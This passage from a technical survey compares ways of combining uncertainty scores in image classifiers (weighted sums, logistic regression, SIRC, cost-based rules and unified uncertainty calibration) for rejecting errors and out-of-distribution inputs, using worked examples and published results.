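Switching to the Laplace variance as the Fisher score could also change the result. This variance does not shrink when the prediction is confident, so it might give the unseen object a z-score of 3.0 instead of −1.2. The unequally weighted sum would then be 1.06, and the system would reject the object. However, the last-layer Laplace variance and SNGP's variance share a formula, so the switch partly amounts to giving the Gaussian process more weight.

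Taking the maximum of the three z-scores ranks the unseen object as the most uncertain image, whatever the other two scores are. But in tests by Dadalto and colleagues, this rule did worse than averaging the z-scores, with an AUROC of 0.874 against 0.893, probably because one noisy score is enough to make a familiar image look uncertain.

The underlying problem with a weighted sum is that it uses the same weights for every image. Malmström and colleagues make this criticism of pooling several classifiers' probabilities with fixed weights, because each classifier may be more reliable on some inputs than on others. Defenders of the sum can reply that a more flexible rule can fail in more ways on images unlike those used to fit it.

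### When averaging reduces noise

There is another argument for a sum, which is that averaging cancels random errors. Suppose $m$ scores measure the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors is $m\sigma^2$ from the individual errors plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average:

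$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}{m}$$

The average of three scores has a third of a single score's error variance $\sigma^2$ if the errors are uncorrelated, two thirds if their pairwise correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, and 93% if it is 0.9. When $\rho$ is positive, adding more scores cannot reduce the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$.

Averaging works only if the scores measure the same thing, because their errors then partly cancel while the measured quantity stays the same. If only one score responds to a problem, averaging shrinks that response too. For example, the unseen object's Gaussian-process score of 4.0 adds only 1.33 to an average of three scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.58, so the response drops from 4 standard deviations to 2.3.

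A weighted sum can help in two ways, each under a different condition. It can cover more kinds of failure if the scores respond to different problems, and it can cancel noise if the scores are repeated measurements of the same quantity. A low correlation between two scores does not show which condition holds, because it could mean either that their errors are independent or that they measure different things.

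In one example where averaging fits, Malmström and colleagues combine the logits of several networks, giving more weight to estimates with lower Laplace variance. For two independent estimates with variances of 1 and 4, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance would be 0.8. Ten networks trained on handwritten digits and combined this way detected pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for a single network and 0.94 for an ordinary ensemble of ten, so most of the gain may come from having more networks. The method can also account for correlated errors, but they say it is unclear how to compute the correlation between networks trained on the same data.

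### The nearest published combinations

No published study appears to add all three scores, so the closest evidence comes from methods that combine some of them or similar ones.

The method Liu and colleagues call MCD-GP runs dropout inside a network that has a Gaussian-process layer built from random Fourier features, instead of adding two separate scores. They describe it as an earlier remedy for the poor calibration of models that join deep networks to Gaussian processes. They also argue that sampling several predictions and measuring distance from the training data bring "complementary benefits".

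The result is less encouraging when both ingredients rely on sampling. Sicking, Kister and colleagues (2021), in *Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism*, built a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. It can produce varying predictions through dropout before the last convolution, through random draws from a latent space (a small set of hidden variables that influence the output), or through both together. They took 50 samples per image and tested how well the entropy of the average prediction separated right pixels from wrong ones. To simulate distribution shift, they turned the images upside down:

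| Source of variation | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, upside-down images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.639 |
| Dropout | 0.943 | 0.657 |
| Latent space | 0.944 | 0.720 |
| Both | 0.944 | 0.714 |

Combining dropout with latent-space sampling brought no improvement over latent-space sampling alone. Sicking and colleagues conclude that both seem to express the same kind of uncertainty, since both approximate a posterior by sampling. This suggests that adding dropout to a Laplace variance, which also measures uncertainty about the parameters, may not help much. The result is less relevant to Gaussian-process variance, which depends on distance. The network also sampled from both sources at once instead of computing two scores and adding them, so a weighted sum might have behaved differently.

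Novello and colleagues describe two earlier methods that are closer precedents for adding scores, though they use different scores. One adds a score from a classifier's features to a weighted score from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The other adds several feature distances, with weights fitted on validation data that include OOD images.

### From the sum to a probability

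The weighted sum ranks images but does not state how likely a prediction is to be right. A logistic map converts it with two parameters, fitted on held-out images for which the right answers are known:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(a + bu)}$$

As long as $b$ is positive, the map leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

Isotonic regression sorts the held-out images by their sums and fits a series of steps to the outcomes, without assuming a particular curve. It chooses the steps that fit best while never letting the probability rise as uncertainty increases. In the five-image example from the AUROC explanation, the predictions from most to least confident were right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Isotonic regression gives them probabilities of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, merging the third and fourth because their outcomes are in the wrong order. Real applications need far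 more images, because a step based on only a few is unreliable. The steps also create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* fits an isotonic map to MSP on familiar validation data, and the same technique would work for a weighted sum. But the probabilities hold only for images like those used to fit the map. With $a = -2$ and $b = 1.5$, the equally weighted sums in the example above give probabilities of 0.95 for the clear cat, 0.32 for the blurred animal and 0.69 for the unseen object. The classifier may well be right on 69% of familiar images with a sum of 0.80. Its true probability of being right on the unseen object is zero, because the object's class is not on its list.

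## How the weights are chosen

Users can set the weights in the weighted sum by hand, fit them to the classifier's errors, or derive them from how serious each kind of mistake is. These options differ mainly in the data they need, which ranges from no labels to examples of the unfamiliar images the system should reject.

An invented example makes the options easier to compare. Suppose each score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, both among the classifier's correct answers and among its errors. On average, errors score higher than correct answers by 1.5 for dropout, 1.2 for Fisher information and 0.5 for Gaussian-process variance. Within each group, dropout and Fisher have a correlation of 0.8, and the Gaussian process is uncorrelated with both. The AUROCs for detecting errors are then:

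| Dropout weight | Fisher weight | Gaussian-process weight | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.856 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.854 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.868 |

The last row has the best possible weights. Only their ratio matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Equal and inverse-variance weights

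Equal weights require held-out images only to scale the scores, and they can't overfit because they aren't fitted. But they can still favor one kind of measurement. In the example, dropout and Fisher largely repeat each other, so two thirds of the weight goes to nearly the same measurement, and the combined score is slightly worse than dropout alone.

Inverse-variance weights, which Malmström and colleagues use to combine the logits of several networks, suit repeated measurements of one quantity:

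$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the measurements are unbiased and their errors are independent, inverse-variance weights give the weighted average with the smallest error variance. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) includes an example that fits a straight line to points with different, known amounts of noise. The maximum-likelihood fit uses these weights, so noisier points have less influence on the line.

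Dropout, Fisher information and Gaussian-process variance don't estimate the same quantity, so there is no common true value against which to measure their errors. One can compute each score's variance across images, but this includes the differences between right and wrong predictions that make the score useful. With inverse-variance weights, a score that was almost the same for every image would get nearly all the weight. The weights would also depend on the scores' units, since multiplying a score by 10 divides its weight by 100. Converting the scores to z-scores removes this dependence, but every variance is then 1, so the weights are equal.

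### Weights from means and covariances

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they combine blood markers to separate patients with a disease from those without it. Su and Liu solved it in 1993 for normally distributed markers. Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, use their solution to study how correlation affects the gain from adding a marker. In terms of errors and correct answers, the best weights are

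$$w \propto (\Sigma_{\text{error}} + \Sigma_{\text{correct}})^{-1} d, \qquad d = \mu_{\text{error}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$$

where each $\mu$ lists the average scores in one group and each $\Sigma$ is that group's covariance matrix. The AUROC is $\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{d^\top(\Sigma_{\text{error}} + \Sigma_{\text{correct}})^{-1}d}\bigr)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. If both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights simplify to $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}d$.

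In the example, the calculation is

$$w_D = \frac{1.5 - 0.8 \times 1.2}{1 - 0.8^2} = 1.5, \qquad w_F = \frac{1.2 - 0.8 \times 1.5}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0, \qquad w_G = 0.5$$

The Fisher score gets no weight, although its AUROC alone is 0.802. Dropout scores are 1.5 higher for errors than for correct answers. Since the Fisher and dropout scores have a correlation of 0.8, we would expect Fisher scores to be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 higher for errors, which is exactly the observed gap. The Fisher score therefore adds nothing once the dropout score is known. The Gaussian process detects errors much less well but gets a positive weight because it provides new information.

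A score that is useless on its own can also improve the combination. Suppose one score has an AUROC of 0.90 and another 0.50, which is no better than guessing. If their correlation is 0.8 in both groups, the formula gives the best combination an AUROC of 0.98. The second score contains much of the first score's noise but none of its signal, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes some of that noise. People often require non-negative weights to keep the sum easy to interpret, but this rules out the gain.

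Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues found that negative correlation gives the largest gains when two markers are equally good. For two markers with an AUROC of 0.70 each, their formula gives a combined AUROC of 0.71 when the correlation is 0.8, 0.77 when it is zero, and 0.85 when it is −0.5. Uncertainty scores from the same network are more likely to be positively correlated, because many of them rise together on difficult images.

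Weights can be sensitive to small errors in the estimated correlation. If the correlation between dropout and Fisher were estimated as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the Fisher weight would be 0.29. If it were estimated as 0.9, the weight would be −0.79. The AUROC would be similar in both cases (0.867 and 0.859, respectively), so a fitted weight is a poor guide to how useful a score is.

The best weights can also depend on how many images the system may reject. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that if the two groups (here, correct and wrong answers) have equal or proportional covariance matrices, one set of weights catches the most bad cases at every false alarm rate. Otherwise, generally no single set is best at every rate. The weights that give the highest AUROC may then be worse than others for a system that can reject only 5% of its correct answers.

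Variances tend to be skewed, so the normal distribution may fit them poorly. According to Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy*, the best combination in general is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a set of scores on an error divided by their probability on a correct answer. This ratio is complicated to calculate, but for normal scores with equal covariances, its logarithm is the weighted sum above plus a constant. With unequal covariances, the logarithm also contains squares and products of the scores.

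### Logistic regression on held-out errors

Logistic regression fits the weights without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. It models the log-odds of an error as a weighted sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{right})} = b + w_D z_D + w_F z_F + w_G z_G$$

The procedure records whether the classifier is right or wrong on each held-out image, then chooses the constant and the weights that make those outcomes most probable. In the invented example, the equation holds exactly, so with enough data the fit recovers the weights 1.5, 0 and 0.5. If 4% of the predictions are wrong and correct answers average zero on each score, the constant $b$ is −4.43. An image with a dropout score of 3 and a Gaussian-process score of 0.5 then has an error probability of 0.58, whatever its Fisher score.

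Logistic regression gives both a ranking and a probability, so the weighted sum of the scores needs no separate conversion to a probability. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019) note in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* that ranking cases by their true probability of being bad catches the most bad cases at every rate of false alarms. If the log-odds of being bad are a weighted sum of the scores, no other rule based on the same scores can rank the cases better.

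When two scores are nearly identical, the fit may give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one. A penalty on the squared weights reduces this instability. It tends to spread the weight across similar scores, so their weights depend less on small differences in the held-out images.

### Optimising the ranking directly

If the log-odds are not a weighted sum of the scores, the weights that best fit the probabilities may not give the best ranking. Meisner and colleagues point out that the fitted combination can have a lower AUROC than one of the scores alone. Maximising the AUROC directly avoids this on the data used for fitting, because the weights can always be set to use only one score.

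The difficulty is that AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs, so it stays constant as the weights change slightly and then jumps when two images swap places. Methods that follow a gradient can't optimise such a function. One solution is to replace each count with a smooth curve:

$$\text{AUROC}(w) \approx \frac{1}{n_e n_c}\sum_i \sum_j \Phi\left(\frac{w^\top(z_i - z_j)}{h}\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n_e$ errors and $j$ over the $n_c$ correct answers, and $h$ controls the smoothness. If an error scores 0.2 higher than a correct answer, the pair counts as 0.98 with $h = 0.1$ but only 0.58 with $h = 1$. A smaller $h$ makes the approximation more accurate but the optimisation harder. The function can also have several peaks, so Meisner and colleagues suggest starting from the logistic-regression weights.

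Todor, Todor and Săplăcan (2014), in *Tools to identify linear combination of prognostic factors*, give the usual estimate for an exhaustive search as $n^d$ evaluations of the AUROC for $n$ distinct observations and $d$ variables. That is a billion evaluations for 1,000 images and three scores. With only three scores, a coarse grid is often enough. If the weights are non-negative, add up to one and change in steps of 0.05, there are 231 combinations. The same grid can be used to minimise AURC, which, like AUROC, has no simple gradient. But AURC gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking, so a few confident mistakes could determine which weights are chosen.

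Meisner and colleagues add a refinement for data from several hospitals. They maximise the average AUROC within each hospital and subtract a penalty for differences between hospitals:

$$\overline{A} - \lambda\sum_c q_c\,(A_c - \overline{A})^2$$

where $A_c$ is the AUROC in hospital $c$, $q_c$ is its share of the bad cases, and $\overline{A}$ is the average weighted by those shares. Suppose two hospitals have equal shares. One set of weights has AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.85, and another has 0.64 and 0.72. The first set has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.68, but with $\lambda = 2$ the penalised values are 0.655 and 0.677. To choose $\lambda$, they leave out one hospital at a time and test the fitted combination on it. Developers of an image classifier could do the same with scanners or cameras, if their held-out images come from several.

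### Weights that vary with the image

A score may deserve more weight on some images than on others. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, propose a rule called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) in which a second score has more influence the more unusual it is. With MSP as the main score, the combined uncertainty is

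$$u = (1 - \text{MSP})\bigl(1 + \exp(-b(s - a))\bigr)$$

where $s$ is a feature-based score that is higher for familiar images. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average of $s$ on familiar images, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. For an image with an average $s$, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on MSP. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the average and 8.4 at five.

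Choosing these settings requires only unlabeled familiar images. The argument for varying the influence of $s$ is that a fixed weight large enough to help detect OOD images also disturbs the ranking of familiar images, for which MSP predicts errors better than $s$ does.

A small network could instead compute the three weights for each image from its features. This is more flexible, but the network would have many more parameters than a fixed sum, so it would need many more examples of errors to train on. It could also produce arbitrary weights for an unfamiliar image, since its training data included no similar images.

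### Why errors are the scarce data

Fitting weights requires a comparison between errors and correct answers, and a good classifier makes few errors. At 99% accuracy, 10,000 held-out images contain only 100 errors. For a score with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap between the two group averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_e} + \frac{1}{n_c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{9{,}900}} = 0.1005$$

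Doubling the number of errors would reduce it to 0.071, while ten times as many correct answers would reduce it only to 0.1001. In the invented example, the Fisher weight has a standard error of about 0.17 with 100 errors and 0.33 with 25, counting only the uncertainty about the gaps.

The measured AUROC is uncertain for the same reason. In the example with 100 errors, its standard error is about 0.018, larger than the 0.014 difference between the best weights and equal weights. Comparing both sets of weights on the same images cancels some of this noise, but the gain would still be hard to confirm. Corrupting the held-out images would produce more errors, but the weights would then be tuned to those corruptions.

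Performance looks too good when it is measured on the images used to fit the weights. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* reports an estimated AUROC of 0.814 for a model of one liver-cancer marker, but an average of 0.775 on data left out of the fit. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the data and tests on the rest, reduces this bias without permanently setting aside many of the classifier's scarce errors.

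### Weights tuned on OOD examples

Including out-of-distribution images when fitting the weights can keep a distance score from getting too little weight. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) does this with a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from a class average relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. The method takes the distance to the nearest class at each layer of the network, and the final score is a weighted sum over the layers.

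Logistic regression sets the weights by learning to separate familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Lee and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 validation images of each kind for every pair of datasets. Layers that don't help separate the two kinds get weights near zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, combining the layers raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984.

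The main objection is that the validation images came from the same OOD dataset as the test images. A detector for house numbers had therefore already seen other house numbers, whereas a deployed system may meet a kind of image that nobody anticipated. In reply, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning without any OOD images. They used familiar images and adversarial versions of them, which contain small changes designed to mislead the classifier. The table gives AUROCs for the full method, which also adds a small amount of tuned noise to each image. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes:

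| Network and training data | OOD images | MSP | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.772 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.758 | 0.982 | 0.823 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.708 | 0.980 | 0.979 |

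The method still beats MSP in every row, so its advantage does not depend entirely on knowing the test shift. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, most of the gain disappears. Lee and colleagues write that tuning without OOD images maintains the method's performance, which is true of the DenseNet in the last row but not of this ResNet. The tuning also set the amount of noise, so the drop is not due to the weights alone.

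A combination can also help on images it was not tuned for. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) combines a simplified Mahalanobis score with ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing MSP. The paper reports better detection even on unseen data.

OOD-tuned weights also suit OOD detection better than selective prediction. If OOD images raised only the Gaussian-process variance in the invented example, the best weights for OOD detection would ignore dropout, while the best weights for detecting errors on in-distribution images give dropout three times the weight of the Gaussian process. Fitting both tasks together gives weights between these two, depending on how many OOD images are in the held-out set.

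### Weights derived from costs

One can avoid this arbitrary choice by stating how much each mistake costs. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that may meet both familiar and OOD images. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar image and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD one. The cost of accepting an error on a familiar image is $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$, so the three costs add up to one. The system should reject an image when the expected cost of answering exceeds that of rejecting, which gives

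$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term contains the probability of an error if the image is familiar. The second contains the density ratio, which is how common such an image is among OOD images compared with familiar ones. With costs of 0.6 for an error, 0.3 for an accepted OOD image and 0.1 for a rejection, three invented images give:

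| Image | Top probability | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.033 | Accept |
| Blurred animal | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.27 | Reject |
| Unseen object | 0.99 | 5 | 1.506 | Reject |

This is a strong argument for adding scores, but only if they are error probabilities or density ratios. Dropout variance, the Fisher trace and Gaussian-process variance are neither, so applying cost-based weights to their z-scores loses the guarantee. Using costs as weights removes the need to fit them, but estimating the density ratio is at least as hard as fitting weights, because it depends on OOD images that the developer may never have seen.

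The costs also have to reflect how often OOD images occur. Xia and Bouganis point out that a developer can decide how bad an accepted OOD image is relative to an ordinary error, but usually knows little about the share of OOD images the system will receive.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the ratio. One converts an existing feature score and uses only familiar images. The other trains the network on familiar images and an unlabelled mixture that includes OOD images. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that counts both errors and accepted OOD images, so lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and random web images as the OOD part of the mixture, the familiar-only method based on the size of the features did better on four of five OOD test sets. When the OOD images in the mixture came from the test dataset, the method trained on the mixture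 did better on five of seven, even though OOD images made up only 10% of this mixture, compared with 90% of the earlier one. Knowing the shift therefore helps here too, and training with OOD images from a different shift can give worse results than training without any.

On ImageNet, the quality of the feature score mattered more than the form of the rule. A score that measures the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data beat MSP on five of eight OOD datasets. A score that measures the size of the features did worse than MSP on all eight. On scene photographs from Places, for example, the rule had an area of 0.191 with the better feature score and 0.261 with the worse one, compared with 0.227 for MSP.

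Narasimhan and colleagues also argue that SIRC may be suboptimal because it multiplies its terms, whereas the best rule adds them. This is consistent with Xia and Bouganis's criticism of weighted sums, because an ordinary weighted sum adds the distance score itself, while the best rule adds a density ratio, which can grow very quickly as an image becomes less familiar.

### The epistemic reject option

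A cost-based rule can also ignore errors that no model could avoid. Franc and Paplham propose rejecting an image when the expected regret exceeds a chosen cost. Regret is the difference between the loss of the trained model and the loss of an ideal model that knows the true probabilities. If every wrong answer costs 1, the expected regret is

$$E(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[\max_y p(y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] - \max_y p(y \mid x, D)$$

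where the average is over the posterior for the parameters $\theta$ given the training data $D$. With dropout passes as a rough stand-in for the posterior, the expected regret is zero for an image whose two passes both give (0.5, 0.5), but 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if they give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A rule based on total uncertainty treats the two images alike. The epistemic rule accepts the ambiguous image and rejects the other if rejection costs less than 0.4.

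If the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the true class, the expected regret equals the mutual information. This is a reason to use mutual information without predictive entropy when someone will label the rejected images to improve the model. It is a poor reason when the aim is to avoid wrong answers, because an unavoidable error can do as much harm as an avoidable one. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule counts both kinds of error. The epistemic rule also assumes that the true label is one of the classifier's classes, so it includes no penalty for accepting an object from a new class.

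Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on synthetic regression data, where they could calculate the posterior exactly. Over 3,000 trials, it had the lowest average regret among accepted predictions at every training set size. With little training data, it performed almost the same as total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. An image classifier would have to approximate the posterior. With dropout, the estimated regret would miss the same confident mistakes that mutual information misses.

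## The case for non-linear fusion

In a weighted sum, low scores can offset a high one. In the three-image example, low dropout and Fisher scores offset a very high Gaussian-process variance, so the system accepted an object from an unseen class. Supporters of non-linear fusion argue that no fixed weights fully solve this problem, because the weights that best rank errors on familiar images differ from those that best detect OOD inputs.

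Suppose a system adds 0.1 to an image's uncertainty for every standard deviation its distance from the training data is above average. An increase from 0 to 1 standard deviation then adds as much uncertainty as an increase from 4 to 5. Many familiar images lie between 0 and 1, where distance is a poor predictor of whether the classifier is right, so the added 0.1 mostly disturbs a good ranking of the images by uncertainty. Hardly any familiar images lie beyond 4. A non-linear rule can ignore the first increase and respond strongly to the second.

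Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, also object to sums that include aleatoric uncertainty. If a classifier of handwritten digits is given a photograph of an animal, no distribution over the ten digits is correct. The aleatoric score is therefore arbitrary, and adding it to a useful epistemic score makes the total arbitrary too.

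### SIRC

SIRC keeps the softmax ranking for most images and lets a second score lower the confidence only when that score is abnormal. Let $t$ be the number of standard deviations by which an image looks less familiar than the average training image. With the usual settings, the SIRC formula given earlier becomes

$$u = (1 - \text{MSP})\bigl(1 + e^{\,t-3}\bigr)$$

Taking the logarithm of the product leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the sum $\log(1-\text{MSP}) + \log(1+e^{t-3})$. SIRC is therefore equivalent to transforming each score nonlinearly and adding the results. It differs from an ordinary weighted sum mainly in that the second score has almost no effect within its normal range.

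Xia and Bouganis designed the rule for selective prediction on a mixture of familiar and OOD images, where the system should reject both errors and OOD inputs. They show that a score can improve OOD detection without improving selective prediction. The energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, separates OOD images from familiar ones better than MSP does. But it does so largely by giving the classifier's errors higher confidence, which makes them harder to distinguish from correct predictions.

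They trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes five times and tested it on nine OOD datasets. The second score in the results below is the residual, the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. ViM is an existing method that adds the residual to the energy score. For each score, the threshold accepts 95% of the correct answers, and the table gives the percentage of bad cases that it also accepts, so lower is better:

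| Score | Errors | All OOD sets | Similar new classes | Colonoscopy images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52 | 43 | 60 | 27 | 57 |
| Entropy | 54 | 38 | 58 | 18 | 52 |
| Energy | 70 | 35 | 69 | 14 | 29 |
| Residual | 96 | 79 | 97 | 100 | 21 |
| ViM (energy plus residual) | 78 | 38 | 80 | 45 | 0.3 |
| SIRC (entropy with residual) | 54 | 30 | 59 | 18 | 5 |

SIRC accepts fewer OOD images than entropy does and about the same number of misclassified images. On the colonoscopy images, where the residual is worse than guessing, SIRC loses less than one percentage point compared with entropy, while ViM loses 30 points compared with energy. SIRC's cautious use of the residual is a disadvantage on random noise, where the residual works well and ViM benefits more from it.

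The comparison with ViM does not isolate the effect of the non-linear rule, because ViM starts from the energy score, which is already poor at detecting errors, whereas SIRC starts from entropy. Xia and Bouganis plot how a sum of a softmax score and a feature score would divide the images, and argue that such a sum can improve OOD detection only by detecting errors less well. But their main results do not include a tuned sum of entropy and the residual, which would be the fairest comparison.

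They also criticise multiplying two confidence scores directly, as the existing method GradNorm does. Suppose two images have MSPs of 0.9 and 0.6 and feature scores of 1 and 2. The products are 0.9 and 1.2, so the second image looks more trustworthy. Adding 10 to both feature scores changes the products to 9.9 and 7.2, which reverses the order. SIRC avoids this by measuring the feature score relative to its average and spread.

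When errors on familiar images cause most of the harm, plain MSP remains the best choice in these tests. SIRC becomes worthwhile as OOD images become more common or more harmful to accept.

SIRC also has difficulty detecting very confident mistakes. Suppose the classifier gives an unseen object an MSP of 0.99, and the object is 4 standard deviations less familiar than average. Its SIRC uncertainty is 0.01 × 3.72, or 0.037, about the same as for an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.965. If the MSP were 0.9999, the object would have to be more than 11 standard deviations less familiar than average to get the same uncertainty as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.6. Gaussian-process variance may never get that far above its average, because it stops rising once an image has almost no similarity to the training data.

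Of the three estimators, Gaussian-process variance is the most natural second score for a plain classifier. The Fisher trace is a poor candidate because it already depends on the softmax probabilities. Variances are often skewed, so taking their logarithm first would probably be better. Otherwise, a few extreme held-out values could inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule misses moderately unfamiliar images.

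### Unified uncertainty calibration

A common rule, called reject-or-classify, rejects an image when its epistemic score exceeds a threshold, often the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out images. Accepted images keep their softmax probabilities.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz identify three faults in this procedure. First, the two kinds of uncertainty cannot influence each other, so the system may reject an unusual image that is easy to classify, or accept an ambiguous image just below the threshold. Second, it rejects images with complete certainty, which is bound to be miscalibrated. Third, it cannot correct an epistemic score that rises too slowly or too quickly compared with the logits.

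Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), needs labelled held-out images from the training distribution but no OOD images. It works as follows:

1. Divide the logits by a temperature fitted on the held-out images.
2. Compute the epistemic score $u(x)$ of each held-out image and find the 95th percentile.
3. Change the labels of the 5% of images above that percentile to an extra class, "none of these".
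4. Fit a curve $\tau$ that converts the epistemic score into a logit for the extra class, by minimising the usual classification loss on the relabelled images.

For a new image, the probabilities over the $K$ ordinary classes and the extra class are

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl(z_1, \dots, z_K, \tau(u(x))\bigr)$$

An invented classifier of cats, dogs and horses shows how the extra logit interacts with the others:

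| Image | Ordinary logits | Extra logit | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 5, 2, 1 | −2 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Blurred animal | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Unseen object | 5, 2, 1 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Unseen object, larger "cat" logit | 10, 2, 1 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The system rejects an image when the extra logit is larger than every ordinary one. The blurred animal has small ordinary logits, so moderate epistemic uncertainty is enough to reject it. The last row shows the risk of letting the two kinds of uncertainty interact. Reject-or-classify would reject both unseen objects if their epistemic score exceeded the threshold, whereas U2C accepts the second because its "cat" logit exceeds the extra logit.

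Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz quantify this trade-off exactly. On OOD images, U2C lowers the error rate by the share of images that only U2C rejects, minus the share that only reject-or-classify rejects. If these shares were 10% and 4%, the error rate would fall by six percentage points. The method therefore depends on the classifier rarely giving large logits to very unfamiliar images, which networks with rectified linear units do not guarantee.

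They tested U2C on ResNet-50 with four epistemic scores. One is the Mahalanobis distance. Of the others, MaxLogit uses the largest logit, ASH sets most of the features to zero before scoring, and KNN measures distance from the nearest held-out images. They used half of the ImageNet validation images for fitting and the other half for testing. The table gives the percentage error of reject-or-classify, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points from switching to U2C. On new classes, any answer other than "none of these" is an error. On the other images, rejection is an error:

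| Test images | MaxLogit | ASH | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, test half | 25.2 (+0.2) | 25.8 (0.0) | 34.1 (−0.5) | 27.4 (−0.3) |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 67.7 (+0.5) | 69.7 (+0.2) | 77.1 (+0.2) | 72.7 (+1.0) |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 79.8 (+0.4) | 78.7 (+0.3) | 87.4 (0.0) | 81.4 (+0.7) |
| Similar new classes (NINCO) | 77.2 (−2.2) | 67.6 (−1.4) | 30.8 (−0.4) | 73.3 (−5.1) |
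| Plants (iNaturalist) | 51.8 (−3.5) | 15.9 (−0.2) | 16.5 (−2.2) | 58.5 (−7.4) |
| Textures | 52.9 (−2.9) | 16.3 (+0.3) | 28.0 (−3.1) | 10.5 (−1.2) |

U2C helps mainly with new classes, and it helps most when the epistemic score performs poorly under reject-or-classify. On corrupted images and artistic renditions, it slightly raises the error rate for most scores. Calibration follows a similar pattern. With KNN, the expected calibration error falls by 5.0 points on iNaturalist but rises by 1.6 on corrupted images and 2.9 on artistic renditions.

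The choice of epistemic score matters far more than the choice of rule. On iNaturalist, the error rate of reject-or-classify ranged from 15.9% to 58.5% depending on the score, while switching to U2C never changed it by more than 7.4 points. U2C also can't correct a score whose scale differs between held-out and test images. With the Mahalanobis score, reject-or-classify had an error rate of 24.9% on the half of ImageNet used for fitting but 34.1% on the other half, and U2C removed only half a point of this increase.

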